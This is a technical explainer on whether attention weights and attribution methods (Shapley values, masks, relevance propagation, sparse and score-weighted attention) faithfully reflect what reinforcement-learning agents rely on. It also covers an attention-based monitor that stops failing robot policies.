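Testing all 17 objects in the largest Box-World training levels takes 18 conditions, or 9,900 episodes at 550 per condition, instead of 18 runs of the network. If none of the 17 objects had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero. Correcting for this by dividing the 5% error rate by 17 makes the intervals about 50% wider, and restoring their original width takes 2.3 times as many episodes.

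We should also hide an object that can't matter, such as a box the agent never gets a key for. If return falls about as much as it did when we hid the object being tested, that drop may have come from the unfamiliar picture rather than the lost information. These intervals describe only one trained network. To make a claim about a type of agent, we need to repeat the test on several networks trained from different seeds.

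The same episodes can show which part of the reward an object affects. When the distractor is visible in the two-lock scene, the agent collects the gem less often, which lowers its return by 0.40. It also earns 0.04 less from opening the correct box and loses 0.04 more in penalties for opening the wrong one. Together, these changes account for the return effect of −0.48. In a driving agent, the same breakdown could show whether an object affects safety or only speed.

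### Two objects with the same information

Even with unlimited episodes, hiding one object at a time can miss an object's effect when another object supplies the same information. Suppose an agent earns 10 if it sees at least one of objects A and B, and 0 if it sees neither. Hiding either object alone leaves the return at 10, so each has a measured effect of 0, although hiding both would reduce the return to 0.

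The opposite problem occurs when the agent needs both objects. Hiding either one then lowers the return by 10, so the two return effects add up to 20, twice the total return.

| | Either object is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Return with A and B visible | 10 | 10 |
| Return with only one visible | 10 | 0 |
| Return with neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Return effect of A | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley value of A | 5 | 5 |

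The values in the last row are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To calculate them, we start with every object hidden, reveal the objects one at a time and credit each object with the change in return when it appears. We then average each object's credit over all possible orders. If either object alone is enough, the first to appear gets 10 and the other gets 0. If the agent needs both, the last to appear gets 10. Each object appears first in half the orders, so its average credit is 5 in both cases.

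The general formula follows from counting orders. With $n$ objects, consider a set $C$ that does not contain object $i$. The members of $C$ can appear before $i$ in $|C|!$ orders, and the remaining objects can appear after it in $(n-|C|-1)!$ orders. Out of $n!$ orders in total, $i$ therefore appears immediately after exactly this set in $|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!$ of them. If $u(C)$ is the expected return with only the objects in $C$ visible, the Shapley value of $i$ is

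$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[u(C \cup \{i\}) - u(C)\big]$$

Beechey and colleagues justify the formula on the grounds that it is the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four conditions. The credits must add up to the difference in payoff between seeing everything and seeing nothing. Two objects that make the same difference to every set must get equal credit, and an object that makes no difference to any set must get none. If we combine two games by adding their payoffs, each object's credit in the combined game must be the sum of its credits in the two games. So when the return is a sum of separate rewards, we can calculate an object's credit for each kind of reward and add the results.

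A parliament of 100 members illustrates the difference between a player's size and its influence. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can win a vote together, but none can win alone, so all three have a Shapley value of one third.

Shapley values can be negative. If an agent that sees neither lock earns 0, the correct lock in the two-lock scene has a Shapley value of 11.09 and the distractor has −0.69, which add up to the agent's expected return of 10.40. But the Shapley value alone can't distinguish an object with a perfect substitute from one the agent can't do without. In the table, both get 5. We should therefore also report the return effect, which measures how the return changes when the agent loses sight of that one object.

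### Separate credits for actions, estimates and return

Beechey and colleagues adapted Shapley values to reinforcement learning by defining a separate game for each of the three things they want to explain. Their players are features, meaning the individual numbers or symbols in the agent's observation, rather than whole objects. The games differ in what $u(C)$ measures when the agent is in state $s$ and only the features in $C$ are visible:

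$$u_{\text{action}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_C = s_C\big], \qquad u_{\text{estimate}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

$$u_{\text{return}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big]$$

The first two formulas average over visited states that match the visible features, as in the road-sign example. In the last formula, $\mu$ is a policy that chooses actions with those averaged probabilities whenever it reaches $s$ and follows the agent's normal policy everywhere else. Only this formula accounts for the consequences of a changed action.

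Beechey and colleagues show how the three credits can differ in a simplified version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses, each earning −1 if wrong. On the empty board, the agent guesses AA. The blank squares where that guess will go get large positive credit for the choice of AA and large negative credit for the value estimate, because the expected return is lower from an empty board than from a later board. Their credit for return is zero because every opening guess leads to the same expected return.

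After the guess, a clue shows that one letter is in the right position, so the code is either AB or BA. The clue gets large positive credit for both the next action and the return, because it narrows the choice to two codes. It gets large negative credit for the value estimate, because a clue of zero would have revealed the code. Someone who relied on the value estimate would think the clue hurt the agent, although it helps the agent win.

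These credits measure an object's effect on return but don't explain it. In a four-by-four game of Minesweeper with two hidden mines, some unopened squares that contain mines get negative credit for return, possibly because seeing a square as unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. Beechey and colleagues tested this explanation by calculating each square's credit for the probability of opening that same square. The credits were positive, which supports the explanation.

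Averaging signed credits over many states doesn't always work as a way to rank objects across a whole game. Every feature's credit for an action averages to zero over the states the agent visits. This is because the average of $u_{\text{action}}(C)$ over those states is the agent's overall probability of the action, whichever features $C$ contains, so adding a feature doesn't change this average. Credits for value estimates average to zero for the same reason. Credits for return can have a non-zero average because calculating them involves following the new actions through the environment.

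The formula for return hides features only in the state being explained. The 2023 version hides them in every state, so it is closer to the return effect used here. Beechey and colleagues averaged that version's credits over the states the agent visits in one small grid and found 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical one. Yet in one square of that grid, the vertical coordinate has a negative effect on return when it is hidden only in that square, so an object can help overall and still mislead the agent at a particular moment.

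We could apply the method to objects by treating all of an object's features as one player. This makes the results easier to read and greatly reduces the number of sets.

### What Shapley values cost

An exact calculation needs the return for every set of visible features. With $n$ features, there are $2^n$ sets, and each requires an average over all states. The 16 squares of the Minesweeper game give 65,536 sets, and the game has about 175,000 states. Beechey and colleagues describe this example as near the limit of what they can compute exactly.

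The 17 objects in a large Box-World level form 131,072 possible sets. At 550 episodes per set, an exhaustive test would take 72 million episodes. Sampling takes far fewer. We can choose a random order, reveal the objects one by one and play one episode at each stage, including one with everything hidden. This takes 18 episodes and gives one noisy estimate of each object's effect. A thousand orders take 18,000 episodes, and if the estimates for an object have a variance of 15, their average has a 95% interval of ±0.24.

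Sampling orders doesn't settle how the agent should act when an object is missing. Averaging over matching states may fail in Box-World because the levels are random, and there may be no other recorded state with all the same objects except one. We would then need to either generate plausible alternatives with a model or paint over the object, which may produce a scene unfamiliar to the agent.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace much of the calculation with neural networks. For return, one network learns how the agent would act with any set of features hidden, and another learns the return that would follow. A final network learns to predict the Shapley values $\hat\phi_i$ directly, by minimising the average of

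$$\Big|\,u(C) - u(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i\,\Big|^2$$

over states and sets of features, drawing the sets in proportion to suitable weights. The method then adjusts the predictions so that they add up to the full difference in return. Once trained, the last network gives credits for a new state in a single pass.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the method for return against exact Shapley values in a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, which is small enough to calculate them. Each network's mean squared error fell below 0.01, so a typical error in a Shapley value was less than 0.1. Each network learned from the output of the one before, so errors also carried over from one to the next.

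They also tested versions with 24, 30 and 36 features. The largest version has at least 280 billion states, and training took roughly the same number of updates in all three. But these larger tests covered only credits for actions and had no exact values to compare them with. A low training error for the last network shows that it reproduces what the earlier network learned, which may be wrong. The method makes Shapley values for return more practical, but its accuracy for return in a game as large as Box-World is still unknown.

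### Playing with only part of the picture

Instead of hiding one object at a time, we can hide everything that seems unimportant and check whether the agent still earns its usual reward. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an additional network, SSINet, to choose what to keep. For each image $s$, it produces a mask $m(s)$ with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The agent itself stays fixed, and SSINet learns by minimising

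$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi(m(s) \odot s) - \pi(s) \big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert m(s) \rVert_1$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. The left-hand term penalises masks that change the agent's action, and the right-hand term penalises masks that keep a lot of the image. Raising $\alpha$ leaves less of the image visible. As in Mask A3C, the mask values needn't sum to 1.

Shi and colleagues then ran agents on the masked images. In a driving simulator where the agent has to stay in its lane, its average return was higher with masked images than with full images on nine of ten maps, over 15 episodes each. The masks therefore kept enough information for driving, and much of what they removed may have distracted the agent.

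This tests whether the visible parts are sufficient, not whether each is necessary. If two objects carry the same information, SSINet's training favors hiding one of them, because this makes the mask smaller without changing the action. The hidden object would still have a positive Shapley value. Multiplying pixels by zero also turns them black, which doesn't remove an object that was already black, so Shi and colleagues had to lighten the images from Atari Tennis.

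In another experiment, they trained new agents that could see only the pixels kept by one of three methods. The table shows average returns over five training runs.

| Game | SSINet masks | Saliency from blurring | Saliency from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

SSINet's masks were clearly the most useful to a new agent, but that agent can learn to use information that the original one ignored, so the result is better evidence of what the masks contain than of what the original agent relied on.

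In the most relevant experiment, Shi and colleagues varied $\alpha$ to produce several masks for the same driving agent, so differences in return came from what each mask showed or hid. They marked the right edge line and the centre line as the features that should matter, and measured how much of these lines each mask kept and how much background it removed. On four maps, the share of the lines kept explained 27% to 55% of the variation in return, and the share of background removed explained less than 9%. The product of the two shares explained 50% to 76%. Keeping the lines mattered more than removing the background, but the best returns came from masks that did both.

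Because people chose the lines in advance, masks score higher on this measure when they match human expectations. The returns provide independent evidence that the lines were useful to this agent, but the experiment compares whole masks, so it can't measure how much return each line contributes.

### Relevance maps and altered Atari games

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compared the importance of whole objects with changes in score. Despite the title, they did not use attention weights. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. They added up the relevance of each object's pixels and averaged it over 50 frames to get the object's share of the relevance.

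They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from stored experience. In agents trained with A2C and PPO, which don't store experience in this way, they received about 20%. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of around 400, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the difference.

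Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play on. They measured the relative change in average reward:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

For DQN and QR-DQN, $\Delta r$ approached −1 during training, meaning the agents lost almost all their reward. For A2C and PPO, it stayed near 0. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any agent.

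The control makes it unlikely that just any change of colour would have ruined the DQN agents' play. But the losses were far from proportional to relevance. Recolouring the bricks had almost no effect where their share of relevance was 20%, while play failed almost completely where the share was three times as large. Recolouring also leaves the bricks' positions visible, so the A2C and PPO agents could still have depended on where the bricks were. Hiding the bricks would test this. The comparison covers only one object and four algorithms, too few to estimate how closely relevance follows effects on return.

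In another of their experiments, simulated arms learned to press the button whose colour appeared on a screen. When the buttons stayed in place, an agent could rely on its sense of its own joints to learn where to move, and needed to see only the screen. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons significantly more relevance. A low share of relevance for the buttons therefore showed only that agents could manage without seeing them when they never moved, not that seeing them was useless for the task in general.

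### Objects that guide the agent but earn no reward

Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong in which they could control which objects affected the reward. One version added a second ball that had no effect on the reward. Trained agents gave most of their relevance to the rewarding ball but still gave some to the other. In 100 trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both, agents mostly chose the rewarding ball but sometimes went for the other. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change these preferences.

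The useless ball therefore influenced the agents' actions without providing any reward. It could still lower their return, because an agent that chases it may miss the rewarding ball. Hiding the useless ball for whole games would show whether this happens often enough to matter. Beylier and colleagues measured only which ball the agents chose, not their return.

In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. An agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. Delfosse and colleagues found this shortcut in 2024 with SCoBots, agents that choose actions from readable properties of objects.

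For an agent that relies entirely on this shortcut, hiding the opponent's paddle would lower the return, while hiding the ball might have little effect. These return effects would correctly show what the agent relies on, but not what produces points in Pong, where a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. Someone who saw a large return effect for the opponent's paddle might wrongly conclude that watching it is necessary for playing well.

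We can detect the shortcut by breaking the connection between the two objects. If the opponent stands still, the game becomes easier for a player who watches the ball, but an agent that watches the opponent's paddle should do worse. A useful second check is to let the opponent move normally and hide only its paddle from the agent, because this leaves the game's difficulty unchanged.

### Comparing return effects with attention weights

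None of the experiments described so far compares a relational agent's attention weight on each object with that object's effect on return. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured changes in a driving plan rather than in return, Zheng and colleagues edited future movements rather than objects, and Beylier and colleagues used relevance instead of attention weights.

An object has a separate attention weight in every frame, head and row, but only one effect on return for a given starting level, so comparing the two requires combining the weights into one number. In Box-World, we could average the weight from the held key to each lock over all steps at which the agent holds that key. We would fix this rule before measuring any returns, because choosing the best of many averages afterwards would exaggerate the agreement between attention and return.

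We could then compare boxes by role, such as the next correct box and the distractor that the same key opens. Averaging over many levels within each role would take far fewer episodes than precisely estimating the effect of every box in every level. Because attention weights are never negative, we would compare them with the absolute size of the effects on return and count the negative effects separately. Also hiding boxes in pairs would show some cases where one object substitutes for another.

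## Designing agents whose attention is a better guide

Comparing attention weights with each object's effect on return can take thousands of episodes, and the result applies only to the agent we tested. We could instead build agents whose weights are easier to trust by limiting how information gets from an object to the action. Each design below prevents some of the ways information can bypass the weights, but not all of them.

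### Passing on only the selected patches

The strictest limit is to give the policy only a few selected parts of the image. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) presents an agent of this kind that drives a car round a track in CarRacing and dodges fireballs in DoomTakeCover.

The agent scales each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. It then computes one table of attention weights between patches and adds up each column:

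$$I_j = \sum_{i=1}^{529} w_{ij}$$

Tang and colleagues describe this as a vote, in which every patch divides one vote among all the patches. The agent selects the ten patches with the highest totals. It passes only their positions (20 numbers) to a small network with memory, which chooses the action.

At any one step, an unselected patch can't pass its content or position to this network, whereas softmax in the agent of Mott and colleagues gives every cell at least a little weight. An unselected patch can still affect the network indirectly, because the network may remember it from an earlier step when the agent selected it, and because it helps determine which patches are selected.

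Suppose an agent selects only one of three patches. Patches A and B each give 0.5 of their vote to A, 0.4 to B and 0.1 to C, while C gives 0.3 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.1 to itself. B is selected, with 1.4 votes to A's 1.3. If we alter C so that it gives 0.6 to A and 0.3 to B, with the other votes unchanged, A is selected by 1.6 to 1.1. C has changed what the network receives without being selected itself. One vote in 529 will seldom decide the result, but a large object covers many patches and so has many votes.

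Selection does not show that a patch matters either, because the agent always selects ten. In DoomTakeCover, some of the selected patches were on the panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that the agent uses them as anchors for judging its distance from the fireballs. But the portrait's position is fixed and gives no information about the current frame, so the agent may have selected these patches only to reach ten. We could test this by replacing their coordinates with constants and letting the agent continue playing.

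Ordinary gradient-based training can't handle selecting a top ten, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly tries out 256 candidate agents and moves towards the better ones. The resulting agent has only 3,667 parameters. It scored 914 ± 15 in CarRacing, where 900 counts as solving the game, compared with 865 ± 159 for an agent that PPO trained on the whole image. In DoomTakeCover it scored 1,125 ± 589, about the same as the best earlier agent. The restriction therefore didn't reduce its reward in these games. Tang and colleagues also changed details such as the background colour and the floor texture without retraining. They report that their agent coped where conventional agents failed, which is closed-loop evidence that it doesn't rely on the scenery.

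Positions were enough here because the agent mostly needs the locations of the road or the fireballs. In Box-World it would also need the colours of the selected patches. Patches are also not objects. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) replaces them with object-like regions. There are fewer regions than patches, and the agent gets more information about each one.

### Weights of exactly zero

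A milder option is to keep the weighted mixture but allow weights of exactly zero. With scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Sparsemax, a common alternative, subtracts the same number from every score and turns negative results into zeros. The number is set so that the weights add up to 1. Here it is 1.25, which gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

The sparse map is easier to read, but Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found no sign that it is more faithful. They tested models on three text classification tasks. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they used gradients to measure how much each input word influenced each of the internal vectors that attention combines. If word $i$ has a share $s_i$ of the influence on a vector and the text has $n$ words, the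 normalised entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \ln s_i$$

is 0 when the vector depends on a single word and 1 when it depends equally on all of them. The vectors did not correspond to single words, whether attention was sparse or not. A zero weight at the position of "not" therefore doesn't remove "not" from the computation, because neighbouring vectors also carry it.

Sparse attention also agreed less with other measures of importance than ordinary attention did. This removes the main reason for assuming that sparse attention is more faithful, but it doesn't prove that it is less faithful, because the other measures have faults of their own.

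The objection is weaker for an agent that receives a list of objects. In its first attention block, each entity describes one object, so a zero weight keeps that object out of the mixture. The objection still applies to later blocks and to entities from convolutional layers.

### STICA's score for each object

STICA, the agent in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, keeps softmax attention but multiplies the weights by learned scores. It divides each image into five slots, and a small network gives each slot $k$ a "causality score" $p_k$, which represents the probability that the slot contains an object relevant to the action or the value estimate. The agent learns these scores without labels showing which objects are relevant.

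With index 0 for the output token, STICA replaces each softmax weight $w_{ij}$ by

$$w'_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}\, m_{ij}}{\sum_{l} w_{il}\, m_{il}}$$

The paper writes the factors $m_{ij}$ as a product of three matrices. Multiplying these out gives, for any slots $k$ and $l$,

$$m_{00} = 1, \qquad m_{0k} = p_k, \qquad m_{k0} = 0, \qquad m_{kl} = p_k p_l + (1-p_k)(1-p_l)$$

In the output row, the agent multiplies each object's weight by its score, then rescales the row to sum to 1. Two slots can exchange information freely if both scores are close to 1 or both are close to 0. In an invented example, the row contains a target button, an obstacle and a slot that shows only the horizon.

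| Entity | Softmax weight | Score | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output token | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Target button | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Obstacle | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Horizon | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The button and the obstacle start with equal weights, but the button ends up with nearly twice as much.

Information can't pass directly from an object with a score of 0 to the output token in any layer, but it can still get there through another object. If the horizon has a score of 0 and the obstacle a score of 0.5, the factor between them is 0.5, so information can pass from the horizon to the obstacle in one layer and from the obstacle to the output token in the next.

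The paper evaluates STICA on eight tasks from Safety Gym, a set of 3D simulations seen from the agent's viewpoint. In four tasks the agent has to reach a marked area, and in the other four it has to press the right button among several while obstacles move around. The table groups the published returns, which are undiscounted and averaged over three training runs. The other agents also learn a model of the environment, but they don't divide the scene into objects.

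| Agent | Four area tasks | Four button tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| STICA | 15.7 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| DreamerV3 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 10.2 |
| TWM | 13.2 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| TD-MPC2 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

STICA's lead over DreamerV3 comes entirely from the button tasks. In the easiest area task, DreamerV3 scored 19.1 and STICA 13.6. Safety Gym also counts safety failures, but the paper reports only reward, so these results don't show whether the agent avoids unsafe behaviour.

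In ablations on two of the button tasks, dividing the scene into objects only in the world model improved little on TWM. Using attention over objects in the policy and value networks helped noticeably, and adding the causality scores produced a further substantial gain.

That gain shows that the scores helped the agent learn these two tasks, but not that they rank objects by their effects on return. Scores that only suppressed the horizon and other useless slots might have helped just as much, even if they ranked the real objects wrongly. To check the ranking, we would have to compare each object's score with its effect on return.

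In the example frames, STICA's value network attends almost exclusively to the rewarded target, and its policy network attends to the target and, to a lesser extent, to other objects. Without the scores, both networks spread their attention over many objects. Part of this contrast comes from the formula itself, which uses multiplication to reduce the weight of every low-scoring object. Training determines which objects get low scores, so the choice of target is a real result, but the low attention to other objects is partly an effect of the formula.

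An attention map with weight only on the target may also indicate a flaw in the value estimate. An obstacle between the agent and the button delays the reward, so an accurate value estimate should usually depend on the obstacle.

The word "causality" makes the scores sound better tested than they are. The paper says it uses the word to mean dependency between tokens, not causation in the causal-inference sense, and it doesn't compare the scores with what happens when an object is absent.

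### The same scores in a planner with tree search

*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) reuses STICA's attention in COMET, an agent that plans by simulating possible sequences of actions before it moves. The paper keeps the name "causality scores" but says they should be read as learned relevance weights, not as independently identified causal effects.

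Vakhitov and colleagues' examples show how much the scores vary between tasks. When the agent had to find the object that differed from the others, the target usually had the highest score. In a harder version, where the other objects shared a colour or shape with the target, the policy network's scores usually favoured the target, but the researchers judged the value network's scores to be wrong. In an object-pushing task, a background slot scored too high near the end of the episode.

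In the shooting game Defend the Line, every object got a high score, including one background object by mistake. When all scores equal 1, the output row of STICA's formula is the same as in ordinary attention, so the scores can hardly have changed the attention map in this game. Vakhitov and colleagues point out that most objects in the game are relevant, and COMET did about as well as the agents they compared it with.

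Calling these scores "wrong" means only that they are implausible. The background slot's high score was still faithful if the value network responded to that slot.

Information can also bypass the scores in more ways in COMET than in STICA. A shared transformer lets every slot attend to every other slot before the slots reach the policy and value networks, so information about an object with a score of 0 may still reach the policy through another slot. The planner also predicts future rewards from the sum of all the slots, without using the scores. Those predictions influence which action it chooses, so even a complete explanation of the policy network would not fully explain the choice.

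### Comparing attention with known interactions

In a simulated world, we can often tell which objects affect each other at a given moment and record this as a graph. For example, if the ball's current state affects where the paddle goes next, the graph has an arrow from the ball to the paddle. We can then check whether we can recover the graph from the attention weights.

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) trains a transformer to predict the next state and multiplies the attention masks of its layers to estimate which parts of the state affect which. When two parts aren't interacting, the method can combine them with parts of other recorded steps to create extra training data. The experiments in a follow-up, *MoCoDA* (2022), assume that the graph of which parts affect which is already available, so they don't test whether attention can find it.

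Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) tested this in *SPARTAN*, using a version of Pong and CREATE, a physics simulation in which balls interact with ladders, walls and cannons. They drew an arrow wherever a transformer's attention weight exceeded a threshold, then counted the missing and incorrect arrows. They chose the threshold that best matched the true graph, which favored attention because no one can choose it that way when the true graph is unknown.

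Their own model, SPARTAN, switches each connection on or off. It draws a value $A_{ij}$ of 1 or 0 for each pair of objects, with a probability that depends on the query of object $i$ and the key of object $j$. Training then looks for the fewest connections that still allow good predictions:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\big[|\bar A|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{prediction loss}] \le \tau, \qquad \bar A = (A^{(L)} + I)\cdots(A^{(1)} + I)$$

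The limit $\tau$ is the loss of a model with every connection switched on. The entry $\bar A_{ij}$ counts the paths from object $j$ to the prediction for object $i$ through all $L$ layers, so an entry of 0 means no path exists. The total number of paths is $|\bar A|$. Attention rollout multiplies similar matrices, but it can't rule an object out because softmax weights are never zero.

The table shows the average number of wrong arrows per graph. Lei and colleagues had no true graph for real traffic and used human judgments instead, which they describe as subjective.

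| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Transformer, attention above a threshold | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| One fixed graph for every moment | 5.42 | 8.77 | – |

In Pong, the transformer's attention wrongly included an arrow from the score display to the ball. Yet the transformer and SPARTAN had similar prediction errors (8.83 and 8.60 in Pong, 0.51 and 0.52 in traffic). Good predictions therefore do not guarantee an accurate graph.

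An arrow that doesn't match the true graph can still correctly show what the model depends on. Lei and colleagues removed objects that, according to the true graph, had no effect on the prediction. The transformer's error changed by an average of 1,140% in Pong and 138% in CREATE, so it depended on irrelevant objects, and some of its wrong arrows may have correctly shown this dependence. Part of the large change in Pong could come from unfamiliar scenes, if the same objects were always present in training. SPARTAN was much less sensitive to the removals.

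In Lei and colleagues' formula, the on-off switch removes an object's value vector from the mixture, but the sum that normalises the weights still includes the object. Even an object with every path switched off could therefore shrink the contributions of the others.

SPARTAN predicts how objects move and doesn't choose actions or collect rewards. The same idea could work for a policy if training minimised the number of objects with a path to the output token while requiring the return to stay as high as with every path open. As with SSINet's masks, training would tend to drop one of two objects that carry the same information, and the graph would correctly show that this agent doesn't use the dropped object.

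*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes later work that extended SPARTAN's technique to trained language models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies this kind of constraint and finds that the computation for a given task concentrates in a few attention heads and connections. It warns against treating these sparse circuits as complete explanations of what a model does.

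### Using attention to stop failing robots

Attention can be useful without explaining anything. For example, if it reliably changes before a robot fails, the change can trigger a stop even if it doesn't cause the failure.

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, built a monitor like this for four policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They weight the attention on each part of the image by its gradient, to reflect its influence on the action, and add it up within the outline of each object. This gives four numbers at each moment: the shares of weighted attention on the objects named in the instruction (the bowl and the plate in "put the bowl on the plate"), on the other object that gets the most, on all remaining objects and on the gripper.

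The monitor compares the course of these numbers with that of a successful episode of the same task, allowing for differences in speed. It stops the robot if the two stay too far apart for three seconds. The monitor needs no examples of failure. To set the limit, Darwish and colleagues found, for each of 63 successful episodes, the lowest limit that would have let it finish. They then used the 61st of these values in ascending order, for a target of 5% false stops.

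They tested it on ten simulated kitchen tasks with reworded instructions, leaving each successful episode out of the calibration when scoring that episode. The last two columns show how many failures the same stopping rule caught using only the share of the named objects or only the robot's movements.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Failures stopped, named objects only | Failures stopped, movements only |
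|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 | 51% | 72% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 | 53% | 80% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 | 40% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 | 82% | 100% |

The full monitor caught 90% of all failures and stopped 4% of successes. Attention on the named objects was much less useful on its own, so low attention to the right object is a poor warning of failure. A monitor that used only movements did nearly as well as the full monitor overall and slightly better for UniVLA, which suggests that much of the warning can also be detected without looking inside the network.

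An operator should trust an alarm less when the policy rarely fails. For π0.5, which seldom failed, five of the 16 stops were mistakes, compared with three of 61 for OpenVLA. The alarm caught all 11 of π0.5's failures, but with so few failures, that result is also compatible with a true detection rate of about 72%.

In most of the missed failures, the robot attended to the right object but failed to grasp or place it properly, so its attention looked normal. Normal attention therefore doesn't indicate that the robot will succeed. The tests used fixed object positions and ran only in simulation, so a new kitchen would need new successful episodes and a new limit. Darwish and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether attention explains behaviour, and they judge their signal by whether it detects failures early enough.

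Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) observed a similar link in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They studied robots that carry on as if they had picked up an object when the gripper is empty. In their examples, these robots attended less to the gripper and the target, and more to the background, than successful ones did. The paper includes representative episodes but no attention statistics, so we can't tell how well attention would separate failures from successes.

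Lee and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity that were stronger in these failures. Without editing attention, they retrained the policy to suppress those patterns and strengthen others associated with success. In two simulated benchmarks, the share of episodes with such an error fell from 55.0% to 33.5% on average. This supports the link between the internal patterns and the failures, but doesn't show whether weak attention contributes to them. To use weak attention to warn of failures, they would first need to measure how often it also occurs in successful episodes.
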